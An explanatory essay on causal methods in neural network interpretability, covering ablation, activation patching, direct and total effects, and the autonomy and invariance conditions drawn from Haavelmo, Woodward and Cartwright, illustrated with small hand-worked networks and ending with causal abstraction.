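# Invariance and autonomy conditions for causal explanations of neural network internals

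## What does it mean to explain a neural network by changing its activations?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of numerical steps. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each step does. A forward pass is one run of the network on a particular input, and the activations are the numbers that the steps produce during that run. To explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs, researchers often overwrite some of the activations partway through a forward pass, let the remaining steps run, and compare the output with what it would have been without the change.

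An experiment that changes a network's activations establishes a fact about cause and effect. That fact explains the network only if further conditions hold, chiefly autonomy (the parts of the network keep their own behaviour when one part changes) and invariance (the causal relation holds over a range of changes). Both ideas come from earlier work in econometrics and the philosophy of causation.

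Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a neural network, yet they still need experiments to explain its behaviour. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this something of a paradox. Networks are closed, deterministic systems, and anyone with the code can trace the operations one at a time, but doing so doesn't answer the questions people actually have, such as whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that even a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one giant composite function, would on its own be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. An explanation has to identify the few operations that matter for a behaviour and state what they contribute, and researchers intervene on the network to find those operations.

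The practice is older than today's language models. In the 1980s researchers disabled units of small networks at random and found that performance declined gradually. Others later disabled chosen units, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain lesions. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the current popularity of causal methods to 2020, when Vig and colleagues scored the neurons and attention heads of language models by their causal effect on the output. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another.)

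### A forward pass as a causal model

In a structural causal model, a separate function computes each variable from other variables or from inputs. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) describes a neural network as such a model. The input data are the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. The activations and the output are the endogenous variables, which the functions determine once the input is fixed.

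A network small enough to work by hand will do as an example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden activations, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

ReLU, a function common in real networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. On the input (3, 1), the network computes h1 = 4 and h2 = 2, so y = 2.

An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its function, from outside while leaving the other functions as they are. Suppose a researcher sets h2 to 0 during the run on (3, 1), usually written do(h2 = 0). In the causal model, the constant 0 replaces ReLU(x1 − x2), and h2 no longer depends on the inputs. The other two functions are unchanged, so h1 is still 4 and y is still h1 − h2, which is now 4. In the software, a line of code overwrites one number partway through the run, and the rest of the program continues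 as before. The two descriptions match step for step, so overwriting an activation is an intervention in the strict sense.

Observing activations gives weaker evidence about how a network works than changing them does. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property of the input off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that any later step uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think the pond represents the word. Setting an activation and watching the output directly tests whether later steps use the information.

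The researcher still has to decide what counts as a variable. The weights determine the computation, but a researcher can divide it into single neurons, attention heads, whole layers, or directions in activation space (weighted combinations of neurons). McGrath and colleagues intervened on whole layers and acknowledged that this was probably too coarse to capture everything of interest.

### Ablation and the choice of a replacement

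Ablation replaces a component's activation to remove the component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation with the component's average activation over some set of inputs, and resampling ablation with the component's activation on another input. Researchers usually repeat resampling ablation with many other inputs and average the effects.

These choices can give completely different results for the same component. The table shows the small network's output on the input (3, 1) after each kind of ablation. Without ablation, y is 2. Mean ablation and resampling also use a second input, (1, 3), on which h1 = 4 and h2 = 0.

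| Replacement value | h1 ablated | h2 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | y = −2 | y = 4 |
| Mean over (3, 1) and (1, 3) | y = 2 | y = 3 |
| Value from (1, 3) | y = 2 | y = 4 |

h1 is the more important of the two activations under zero ablation, but it has no importance under the other methods. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. Here h1 is 4 on both inputs, so these methods leave it unchanged.

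Zero ablation does delete the constant part, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. In the small network, setting h1 to 0 gives an output of −2, which no pair of positive inputs could produce. McGrath and colleagues therefore prefer resampling, which only uses values that the component takes on real inputs. Still, ablating to zero can do significantly less damage than ablating to the mean, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in experiments on image classifiers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen to keep the model's loss as low as possible. No replacement value simply removes the component, so an ablation result always compares the ordinary activation with a particular substitute.

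### Activation patching

In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, the researcher copies an activation from the run on one input into the run on another. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a typical case with two prompts and three forward passes. In the first two passes, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third pass repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift in this context. Researchers then repeat the procedure across layers and positions to find where patching has this effect.

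The input that shows the behaviour of interest is the clean input, and its altered counterpart is the corrupted input. Take (3, 1) as clean and (1, 3) as corrupted in the small network:

- Clean run: h1 = 4, h2 = 2, y = 2.
- Corrupted run: h1 = 4, h2 = 0, y = 4.
- Corrupted run with h2 from the clean run: y = 4 − 2 = 2.
- Corrupted run with h1 from the clean run: y = 4 − 0 = 4.

Researchers often report the result as a share of the gap between the two runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines this share, called recovery, as the patched score minus the corrupted score, divided by the clean score minus the corrupted score. For h2, this is (2 − 4)/(2 − 4) = 1, which is full recovery. For h1, it is (4 − 4)/(2 − 4) = 0.

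Yet h1 is a cause of y, because it appears in the equation for y and any change to its value changes the output by the same amount. The patch did nothing because it replaced a 4 with a 4. If we keep the clean input but use (5, 3) as the corrupted one, the result reverses. The corrupted run then has h1 = 8, h2 = 2 and y = 6. Patching h1 restores the output to 2, while patching h2 has no effect. The two experiments use the same network and differ only in the pair of inputs.

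The same thing happens in language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them will find components that depend on which leader is named, but it will miss components that are unaffected by that change, such as any that make the answer a country. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) even says that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

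The direction of copying also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they suffice to restore the behaviour, from noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the clean ones. Suppose a component C outputs 1 only if two other components, A and B, are both 1, as they are on the clean input, and that both are 0 on the corrupted input. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still 0, but noising A alone destroys the behaviour. If C requires only one of the two, denoising A alone restores the behaviour and noising A alone does nothing. When C requires both, denoising A gives a null result even though A carries half of what C requires, so a null result does not establish that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which is the conventional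 reading given in *PatchLens*.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much the noising effect exceeds the denoising effect. They call this difference the interaction. It equals the output of the clean run, minus the outputs of the denoised and noised runs, plus the output of the corrupted run. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when C requires both A and B, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either is enough. It is always 0 when the later computation only adds and subtracts, as it does for h2 in the small network, where the original pair of inputs gives 2 − 2 − 4 + 4 = 0.

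Real networks do more than add and subtract. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their noising effects and then by their denoising effects. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019. A ranking of components by importance can depend heavily on the direction in which the researcher copied activations.

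### Total and direct effect

An activation can influence the output along several routes, and different measurements include different routes. The total effect of changing a variable is the change in the output when everything downstream is allowed to respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when the researcher makes the same change but holds all the other variables at their values from the ordinary run. Ablation and patching usually measure total effects. In the small network the two effects are equal, because neither hidden activation feeds into the other. They can differ in language models, where components in later layers take in the outputs of earlier ones.

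McGrath and colleagues use a model of a few equations to show how much they can differ. Let u be the input, x = u, m a function of x and u, and y = x + m. Take u = 5 and consider two versions of m.

In the first version, m = −x, so m cancels whatever x contributes and y is 0. In the second, m is 0 when x equals u and equals u otherwise, and y is ordinarily 5. If we set x to 0, y stays at 0 in the first version. In the second, m jumps from 0 to 5, so y stays at 5. In both versions, the total effect of removing x is zero, but the direct effect, with m held at its ordinary value, is a drop of 5.

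Ablating x in either system would leave the output unchanged. That result is correct about x's total effect but badly wrong as a description of what x was doing in the ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues devised these two cases because they had seen patterns like both in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

### From an effect to an explanation

Copying h2 from the run on (3, 1) into the run on (1, 3) changed the output from 4 to 2. The experiment shows that this change had this effect on these inputs, and no later finding will make that false. An explanation of how the network computes its output is a different claim, and the two are easy to confuse.

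The four runs on the original pair of inputs cannot rule out the false hypothesis that the output depends only on h2, with y = 4 − h2. This equation fits the clean run, the corrupted run and both patched runs exactly, so someone who could not see the network's equations might naturally accept it. It fails on the input (5, 3), where h2 is 2, so it predicts an output of 2, but the network gives 6. Testing more swapped pairs would not have revealed the role of h1, because swapping two inputs never changes their sum and patching h1 would therefore have had no effect.

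Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a causal mechanism as a function that transforms some variables of a model, the causes, into others, the effects. By this definition, the second claim is much stronger because a function specifies the effects for every setting of the causes, while a patching experiment tests only a handful. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same distinction using a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers replace an activation and the rate of refusal changes, they may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to bypass refusal.

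Some researchers would rather give up the second claim. Joshi and colleagues discuss pragmatic interpretability, a recent movement that proposes working towards measurable goals instead of trying to understand a model through its internals. On this view, if an intervention reliably reduces some bad behaviour, there is no need to ask whether it acts on the true mechanism. That is reasonable for anyone who will use the network only under the conditions of the test, but few people will. Joshi and colleagues answer that one still needs to know when success on the proxy should generalise and when it may not, and that this is a causal question.

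*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the main risks in using patching results to argue for a circuit, a set of components responsible for a behaviour. Researchers may have patched correlated variables together or pushed the network into states outside its normal range. Several circuits may produce the same behaviour, or the proposed explanation may cover only a narrow set of inputs. To withstand these objections, an explanation must meet several conditions. The mechanisms it names must be autonomous, so that each stays the same when a researcher changes another. The relation between cause and effect must be invariant over a stated range of inputs and interventions, not just for the pair tested. If the explanation is a simpler algorithm, interventions on it must have the same results as the matching interventions on the network, a relation called causal abstraction. Any equality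 the explanation relies on must follow from the mechanisms, not from the particular inputs or weights examined. The alignment map, which matches parts of the network to variables of the algorithm, must not be so flexible that it could fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. The effect must travel along pathways that are active when the network runs normally, since an unusual activation can switch on others. Because training shapes all the parts of a network together, researchers must also check whether other components have compensated for a missing one before they conclude from a small effect that it plays a small role.

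## What do autonomy and invariance require, and does a network have them?

Economists developed the idea of autonomy to deal with equations that fitted their data well and then stopped working. Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) describes how this usually happened. An equation with fewer variables than theory calls for would fit the observations but fail on new data, which a different simple equation would fit.

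Haavelmo used a car to explain autonomy. If someone drives the car on a flat, dry road and records its top speed at each position of the gas pedal, the resulting curve may be accurate enough to drive by. But it doesn't show how the car works, and a fault in any working part could make it false. The curve has very little autonomy, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy, because they describe how some parts of the car work whatever happens in the others.

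Haavelmo took the term "autonomy", and many of the ideas, from a memorandum that Ragnar Frisch wrote for a 1938 conference in Cambridge. Kawalec (2017), in *On the origin and meta-principles of causal inference*, considered several other possible influences and also concluded that Frisch was the most likely source. Frisch used the word for any feature of an economy, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change. According to a comment in the proceedings of the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the economist Koopmans used the word in a related way, calling a relation autonomous if it can be taken out of one model and inserted into another.

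### Degrees of autonomy

A relation is confluent, in Haavelmo's terminology, if it results from combining two or more other relations. The small network from the previous section contains one. Its equations are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2. If both inputs are positive and x1 is at least as large as x2, neither ReLU has any effect, and the equations combine to

y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2

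This formula is simpler than the network and fits every such input exactly, but it depends on all three functions. If a researcher sets h2 to 0, the output on (3, 1) becomes 4, while the formula still gives 2. The equation y = h1 − h2 still holds after the change.

Haavelmo also proposed measuring a relation's autonomy by the share of all the structures a system might conceivably have in which the relation holds. The larger the share, the more autonomous the relation. For the small network, suppose this class contains the eight versions made by either keeping each of the three functions or replacing it with the constant 1. The relation y = h1 − h2 holds in the four versions that keep the output function, while y = 2·x2 holds only in the original.

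The answer depends on which structures go into the class. Haavelmo accepted this and regarded autonomy as highly relative, since any system of relations might follow from a more basic system that survives more kinds of change. Mathematics can't identify the basic system, because many rewritings of the same equations describe the data equally well. Finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge of what could change, and Haavelmo called it an art. He also distinguished autonomy from persistence, since a relation with little autonomy may last for decades because nothing happens to upset it.

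Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence from its factual influence, which anticipated a problem with activation patching. Potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed. Factual influence is how much the factor contributes to the variation in a particular set of data. Haavelmo suggested measuring factual influence by replacing the factor with whatever constant gives the smallest squared error. This is close to the optimal ablation that interpretability researchers proposed eighty years later. In the small network, raising h1 by 1 raises y by 1, so h1 has potential influence. But h1 is 4 on both (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the best constant is 4, the error is zero and h1 has no factual influence on this pair. h2 is 2 on the first input and 0 on the second, so the best constant is 1, the squared errors add up to 2 and h2 has factual influence.

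### What counts as an intervention

In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2014) traces the modern treatment of interventions to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo. Haavelmo imagined a government that adjusts its spending to hold national income at a given level. To work out what would happen to consumption, he changed the equation for income and kept the equations for consumption and private investment. In 1960 Strotz and Wold simplified the procedure by deleting the equation altogether, which became the do-operator. Pearl uses the same replacement to define what Y would have been if X had been different, with all outside factors unchanged.

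The procedure gives correct answers only if the remaining equations stay true after the change. Each equation therefore has to represent a mechanism that someone could disrupt without disrupting the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows how much depends on choosing the right equations. Take the system

Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

and substitute the equation for Y into the equation for Z, which becomes Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The original and the substituted system have the same solutions, so no amount of passive observation of X, Y and Z will tell them apart. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and no error terms, X = 1 gives Y = 2 and Z = 7 in both. But suppose someone sets Y to 0. Z should then fall to 1 according to the original system, and stay at 7 according to the substituted one.

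Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, including any that leads from X to Y. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use interventions to explain what it means for X to cause Y. The philosopher James Woodward avoided the problem in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003) by defining an intervention I on X with respect to a particular effect Y. It has to meet four conditions:

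- I is the only cause of X, and overrides whatever determined X before.
- I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
- No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

A drug trial without a placebo violates the second condition, because treatment may help patients simply by making them expect to recover. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and sets a barometer's needle to match violates the third condition. The needle will still predict storms, but only because the air pressure causes both the storms and the experimenter's choice of setting.

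### The range of an invariant relation

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, calls a generalisation invariant if it continues to hold under some class of interventions on the conditions it mentions, and correctly describes how the outcome responds. Surviving other kinds of change isn't enough. For example, the generalisation that all the coins in someone's pocket are dimes stays true when the weather changes, but it isn't invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn the penny into a dime.

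Coulomb's law lets a physicist calculate the electric field around a long charged wire, and how the field would differ with more charge, at a greater distance, or with the wire bent into a circle. The calculation also shows that some things make no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. Woodward holds that answering a range of such what-if questions is necessary and sufficient for an explanation.

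On this account, a relation can explain something without being a universal law. Woodward discusses equations that predict a plant's height from the amounts of water and fertiliser it gets. Such an equation might hold for the amounts a gardener would use but fail in a flood. It would still explain differences in height among ordinary garden plants, though a relation that also held in floods would explain more.

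The same goes for y = 2·x2 in the small network. When both inputs are positive, raising x2 by 1 raises the output by 2, as long as x2 stays no larger than x1. The formula fails outside that range, and on (1, 3) it gives 6 while the network gives 4. So the formula is invariant over a sizeable range of interventions on the inputs, even though it has almost no autonomy with respect to changes inside the network. Anyone who proposes an explanation of a network has to say which inputs it covers and which internal changes it should hold under.

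Even within the range, the size of an effect can depend on everything else that influences the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore defines the effect of changing X relative to background circumstances, as the value of Y under one setting of X minus its value under another in those same circumstances. For a network, the circumstances include the rest of the input and all the activations that the intervention doesn't reach.

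### Machines without autonomous parts

Many working machines are not modular. Cartwright's example in *Causation* is the carburettor, which mixes petrol and air in older car engines. Several causal laws determine how much petrol reaches the chamber. For example, one relates the air pressure to the suction of the pistons and the throttle setting, and another relates the airflow to the air pressure. Each law has a coefficient that depends on the shape of the chamber, so an engineer who wants to change one law has to redesign the carburettor, which changes the others too. The design is still good engineering, because using one shape to secure several causal connections saves space and material. Cartwright contrasts the carburettor with a circuit diagram that Pearl used in a lecture, in which every connection has its own physical mechanism.

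Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, gives another example, a toaster whose lever moves the rack and also breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move it separately while the toaster is intact, yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. She also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a sealed cover that nobody can penetrate without affecting all the parts at once. If causation required modularity, we would have to accept one of two unattractive conclusions, either that such a device is impossible or that nothing inside it causes anything.

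Cartwright accepts the experiments as tests of causal claims. She proves that in linear, deterministic systems where each variable has its own independent cause, an equation is causally correct exactly when it predicts the right differences as those causes vary one at a time. But she objects that defenders of modularity treat a condition that makes causal claims easy to test as part of what causation is.

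In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) replied to Cartwright's criticisms of an earlier essay. They acknowledged gaps in their argument for the causal Markov condition and reconstructed the argument. Under this condition, once a variable's direct causes are fixed, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect. They were not persuaded by some of her claims about causation and manipulation, but didn't try to answer all of them.

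The more general answer in Woodward's book is that two mechanisms are distinct only if some possible change could disrupt one without the other. On this view, the carburettor has fewer mechanisms than Cartwright has equations. This protects modularity from the counterexample, but it also makes modularity much less informative, because any system that seems to lack it has just been divided up wrongly.

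According to Cartwright, Hausman also argues on empirical grounds that the complete cause of anything is so complex that two effects will nearly always have some causes they do not share. These unshared causes would make it possible to manipulate the effects separately. Cartwright grants that this may be plausible for one-off events. She doesn't think it works for a machine whose behaviour repeats because of a single underlying structure, and the carburettor example supports her view.

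The sealed device is less of a problem for Woodward, who never required interventions to be physically possible. Pearl's answer to cases in which one change has several consequences is to model them all. If reshaping the chamber alters four equations, we should use the model to work out what happens when all four change, and asking about only one is the questioner's mistake. Pearl says the same about the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that large economic models failed because the relations in them changed along with government policy. This is a good answer when someone knows what the side effects will be, as an engineer working on a carburettor usually does, but a government introducing a new policy may not know them.

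Some systems only look as though their parts cannot vary separately. In *The Manipulated Mechanism*, Goodman-Wilson (2011) defends modularity against the charge that it does not apply to biology, starting with Hodgkin and Huxley's experiments on nerve cells. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes through a pair of feedback loops. Hodgkin and Huxley used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage fixed, which the cell would never have done on its own. This broke the loops and allowed accurate measurements.

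Cartwright concludes that it makes perfect sense to ask what an intervention on one cause would do in a modular system, but that many systems are not modular. So the practical question for someone studying a neural network is whether the parts they have in mind can change one at a time.

### Mechanisms that carry no information about each other

Machine-learning researchers have added a stronger requirement, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which states that the mechanisms of a system neither influence one another nor contain information about one another. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate it with altitude and temperature in their textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017). The physics by which altitude affects temperature is the same in Austria as in Switzerland, even if the two countries' towns lie at different heights. Knowing those heights doesn't help in working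 out the physics.

The requirement that mechanisms do not influence one another is autonomy again. The requirement that they do not share information goes further, and description length makes it precise. Two mechanisms are independent if the shortest description of both together is about as long as their separate shortest descriptions combined. They share information if knowing one lets us describe the other more briefly.

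In the small network, h1 and h2 are each the ReLU of a weighted sum, with weights (1, 1) for h1 and (1, −1) for h2, so flipping the sign of the second weight turns one function into the other. Yet overwriting h1 leaves the function for h2 unchanged. Mechanisms can therefore be autonomous while a network runs and still carry information about each other.

One would expect this in trained networks, because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single measure of error. Joint training also makes exact coincidences between mechanisms less surprising than if the mechanisms had separate origins, so Pearl's stability assumption, which rules out such coincidences, is harder to take for granted.

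### Single activations and weights

Overwriting an activation does not change any weight or the function that computes any other activation, so single units are modular by construction, and Cartwright's objection does not apply to them. Even if two neurons had identical weights, so that their activations were always equal, a line of code could change one without changing the other, whereas the lever and rack of an intact toaster can only move together.

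Such an intervention also meets Woodward's conditions almost automatically, because the code overrides everything that previously determined the activation, affects the output only through that activation, and leaves the input unchanged. A researcher can still violate the third condition by choosing the new value to suit each prompt and then comparing outputs across prompts, which is the same mistake the experimenter with the barometer made.

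Autonomy concerns functions, so it doesn't fail when other activations take new values after the intervention, as they often will. In the examples from McGrath and colleagues, a second component made up for the removal of the first. The function that computed the second component was the same before and after the removal, but its input was different.

Researchers can also edit the weights, which changes a mechanism rather than a value during one run. If an edit changes the function for h2 to ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), the functions for h1 and y stay the same, so the small network is modular under this kind of change too.

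Language models meet the autonomy condition less well, because they apply the same weights at every position in a text. A patch can change an attention head's output at the fourth word only, but an edit to the head's weights changes its function at every word of every prompt. Like the shape of the carburettor's chamber, the shared weights fix many relations at once, so nobody can use them to change one relation alone. A result from patching at one position is therefore a poor guide to what an edit to the weights would do.

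### Effects across inputs

Autonomous functions don't guarantee that any particular effect is invariant. The false hypothesis from the previous section, y = 4 − h2, fitted all four runs on the original pair of inputs because h1 was 4 in each of them. It fails on the input (5, 3), which raises h1 to 8 without changing any weights, just as the curve for the gas pedal fails on the first hill.

A relation can fail in this way just outside the range of ordinary tests. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this. Examining the model's internals revealed neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the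 error easy to explain and to anticipate in other pictures. The relation between the object in a picture and CLIP's classification had been invariant over a range that excluded written labels.

### Circuits

A description of what a circuit does is usually a confluent relation. For example, the description of a circuit as supplying the right name in the previous section's sentence about John and Mary combines the functions of several attention heads with assumptions about the activations that reach them and about what later components do with the result. Even if each head's function is autonomous, the description can fail when a component outside the circuit behaves unusually.

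How demanding a test should be depends on the researcher's notion of autonomy. It would be enough for Frisch's notion to change other parts of the same network and check that the circuit still does its job. Koopmans's notion is stricter, and the circuit should also work when moved into another suitable network. An ordinary ablation experiment tests neither condition, because it removes the circuit and measures the drop in performance.

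### High-level variables

Explanations of networks often refer to variables that no single neuron encodes, such as the subject of a sentence or whether a request is harmful. For these variables, modularity can fail for mathematical reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space that are almost perpendicular to one another. If so, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, but the features cannot all vary independently.

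If a layer has two neurons and three features in directions 120 degrees apart, moving the activations one unit along the first direction also moves them by −0.5 along each of the others. No feature can therefore change alone, although either neuron can. In a layer with thousands of neurons these side effects may be tiny, and a later ReLU may remove small values, so the features could be modular for practical purposes over some range. Researchers would have to measure this, because the way the software works doesn't guarantee it for features.

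An intervention can also be valid for the activations it sets but invalid for the variable the researcher cares about. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the sum of the inputs affects the output of the small network. They copy both hidden activations from the run on (5, 1), where the sum is 6, into the run on (3, 1), where it is 4. The output stays at 2, so the sum appears to have no effect. But the patch also changed the difference between the inputs from 2 to 4, and the difference is another cause of the output. The patch therefore breaks Woodward's fourth condition as an intervention on the sum, though it is a valid intervention on the pair of activations. Setting h1 to 6 and leaving h2 alone changes only the sum, and the output rises to 4.

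### Further training

All of this applies to a network with fixed weights. Once training resumes, changing one mechanism can cause the others to change. Suppose a researcher fixes h2 at 0 in the small network and then trains the two weights of h1 on the input (3, 1), with the original output of 2 as the target. The output is now 4, so the error is 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times the corresponding input, or 6 and 2. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights of h1 from (1, 1) to (0.94, 0.98), which lowers h1 from 4 to 3.8 on this input.

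If the researcher had left h2 alone, the error would have been zero and the weights of h1 would not have changed. So h1 is autonomous with respect to h2 during a run, but not during training. Lucas found a similar problem in economics, where people adapt to a new policy and the equations that described their behaviour under the old one stop being true. Developers often train models further after release, or after removing some unwanted behaviour. An explanation that was correct for the earlier weights may not be correct for the new ones, so it has to be checked again.

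### Does full access settle the matter?

Anyone who has the weights can establish whether single units are autonomous mechanisms by reading off each unit's function and confirming that overwriting one activation does not change the others' functions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) grant that researchers know essentially everything about a network at the level of its matrix multiplications and can intervene anywhere with arbitrary precision. They deny that this amounts to understanding, because it does not identify the variables that matter in the computation or explain why the network generalises to new inputs as it does.

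Millière and Buckner (2024) take the same side in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, accepting Woodward's account of causation and recommending that a network be altered piece by piece to discover what each part contributes. Kästner and Crook add that, during training, components take on specialised roles that the programmers do not usually anticipate. They recommend experimenting on a complex network to discover its functional parts, as one would with an organism.

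None of these works defends the opposite view, but Woodward's own theory provides an argument for it. If answering a range of what-if questions is enough for an explanation, a complete copy of the network looks like an ideal explanation, because anyone can run it with any input and any intervention and get the right answer.

A copy of the network seems to lack the generality of the physicist's calculation for the charged wire. The calculation covers a whole range of cases at once, and separates the factors that matter, such as charge and distance, from those that don't, such as the metal. Running the network gives one answer at a time and leaves the user to work out which factors matter. The copy is an excellent tool for finding invariant relations, but it isn't a description of them. Kästner and Crook also point out that exhaustive testing is often infeasible because there are too many possible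 inputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a faithful explanation should match the network's activations at each layer as well as its output. By this standard, y = 2·x2 is a poor explanation of the small network, even on the inputs where it is always right, because nothing in it corresponds to h1 or h2. The standard assumes that the network has a definite internal explanation that researchers can extract.

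Williams and colleagues are more sceptical of the search for one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and treat the mechanisms at each level as real. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is close to Haavelmo's position that autonomy is relative to the changes one has in mind. Researchers then have some freedom in choosing the parts, but they can still be wrong about whether the parts they choose are autonomous.

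A network may also have no useful set of parts above the level of single units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise well, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false.

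## When does a simpler algorithm explain what a network computes?

Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. Correct totals don't favour this claim over the alternatives, because a network that added the last two numbers first would give the same totals. The two procedures differ only in their intermediate steps, so the evidence has to come from the network's intermediate activations.

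Causal abstraction is a theory of what counts as evidence that a simpler algorithm explains what a network computes. It treats the network and the algorithm as two structural causal models, and the test is whether matching interventions on them have matching results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory for neural networks and describes ablation, activation patching and many other methods as special cases of it.

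### Intervening and translating in either order

The algorithm in the claim has one intermediate variable, S:

S = a + b

output = S + c

For the detailed model, take a small network that computes the same totals:

p = a + 2b

q = a

r = c

z = (p + q)/2 + r

S equals the average of p and q, and no single activation equals it. The alignment map τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Here it leaves the inputs unchanged, turns p and q into S = (p + q)/2, turns z into the output and drops r. A second map, ω, translates interventions. It translates setting p to 14 and q to 4 into setting S to 9, so these settings are one way to implement the high-level intervention S = 9 in the network.

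Now take (1, 2, 3) as the base input, on which the patched run takes place, and (4, 5, 6) as the source input, which supplies the activations. There are two ways to work out what the algorithm's variables should be after the patch:

- **Intervene, then translate.** The source run has p = 14 and q = 4. Copying both into the base run, where r is 3, gives z = 9 + 3 = 12. The alignment map translates this state into S = 9 and an output of 12.
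- **Translate, then intervene.** The patch translates into S = 9. Running the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) with S held at 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12.

The network passes because the results agree. In general, let L be the network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on the network, including the choice of base input. Solve stands for the values that all of a model's variables take when it runs. The requirement is

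τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every i that ω translates. Neither input gives 12 in an ordinary run (the totals are 6 and 15), so the match depends on what the network does with the copied activations. One match is still weak evidence. For this pair, an algorithm that adds b and c first also predicts 12 when its own intermediate sum comes from the source, since 1 + 11 = 12.

### Constructive abstraction

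The formula alone allows many choices of the two maps. Constructive abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019, ties the maps to parts of the network. The researcher sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping clusters, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for everything the algorithm ignores. A separate map computes the value of each algorithm variable from its cluster. These cluster maps determine both τ and ω, so the researcher cannot rescue a failing explanation by adjusting the translation of interventions separately.

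Only interventions on whole clusters test the algorithm. Copying p without q gives z = (14 + 1)/2 + 3 = 10.5, but if the inputs are whole numbers, no input produces p = 14 together with q = 1. The algorithm makes no prediction about that patch, so the result is not evidence against it. Every way of producing the same high-level value must have the same effect. Another source that starts with 1 and 8 also has S = 9, but with p = 17 and q = 1. Copying both values into the base run gives 12 again, as the algorithm predicts.

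Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment of this kind amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into clusters, and merging some of the clusters' values. They illustrate the three operations with a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers:

y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

z = (y1 + y2 + y3)/2

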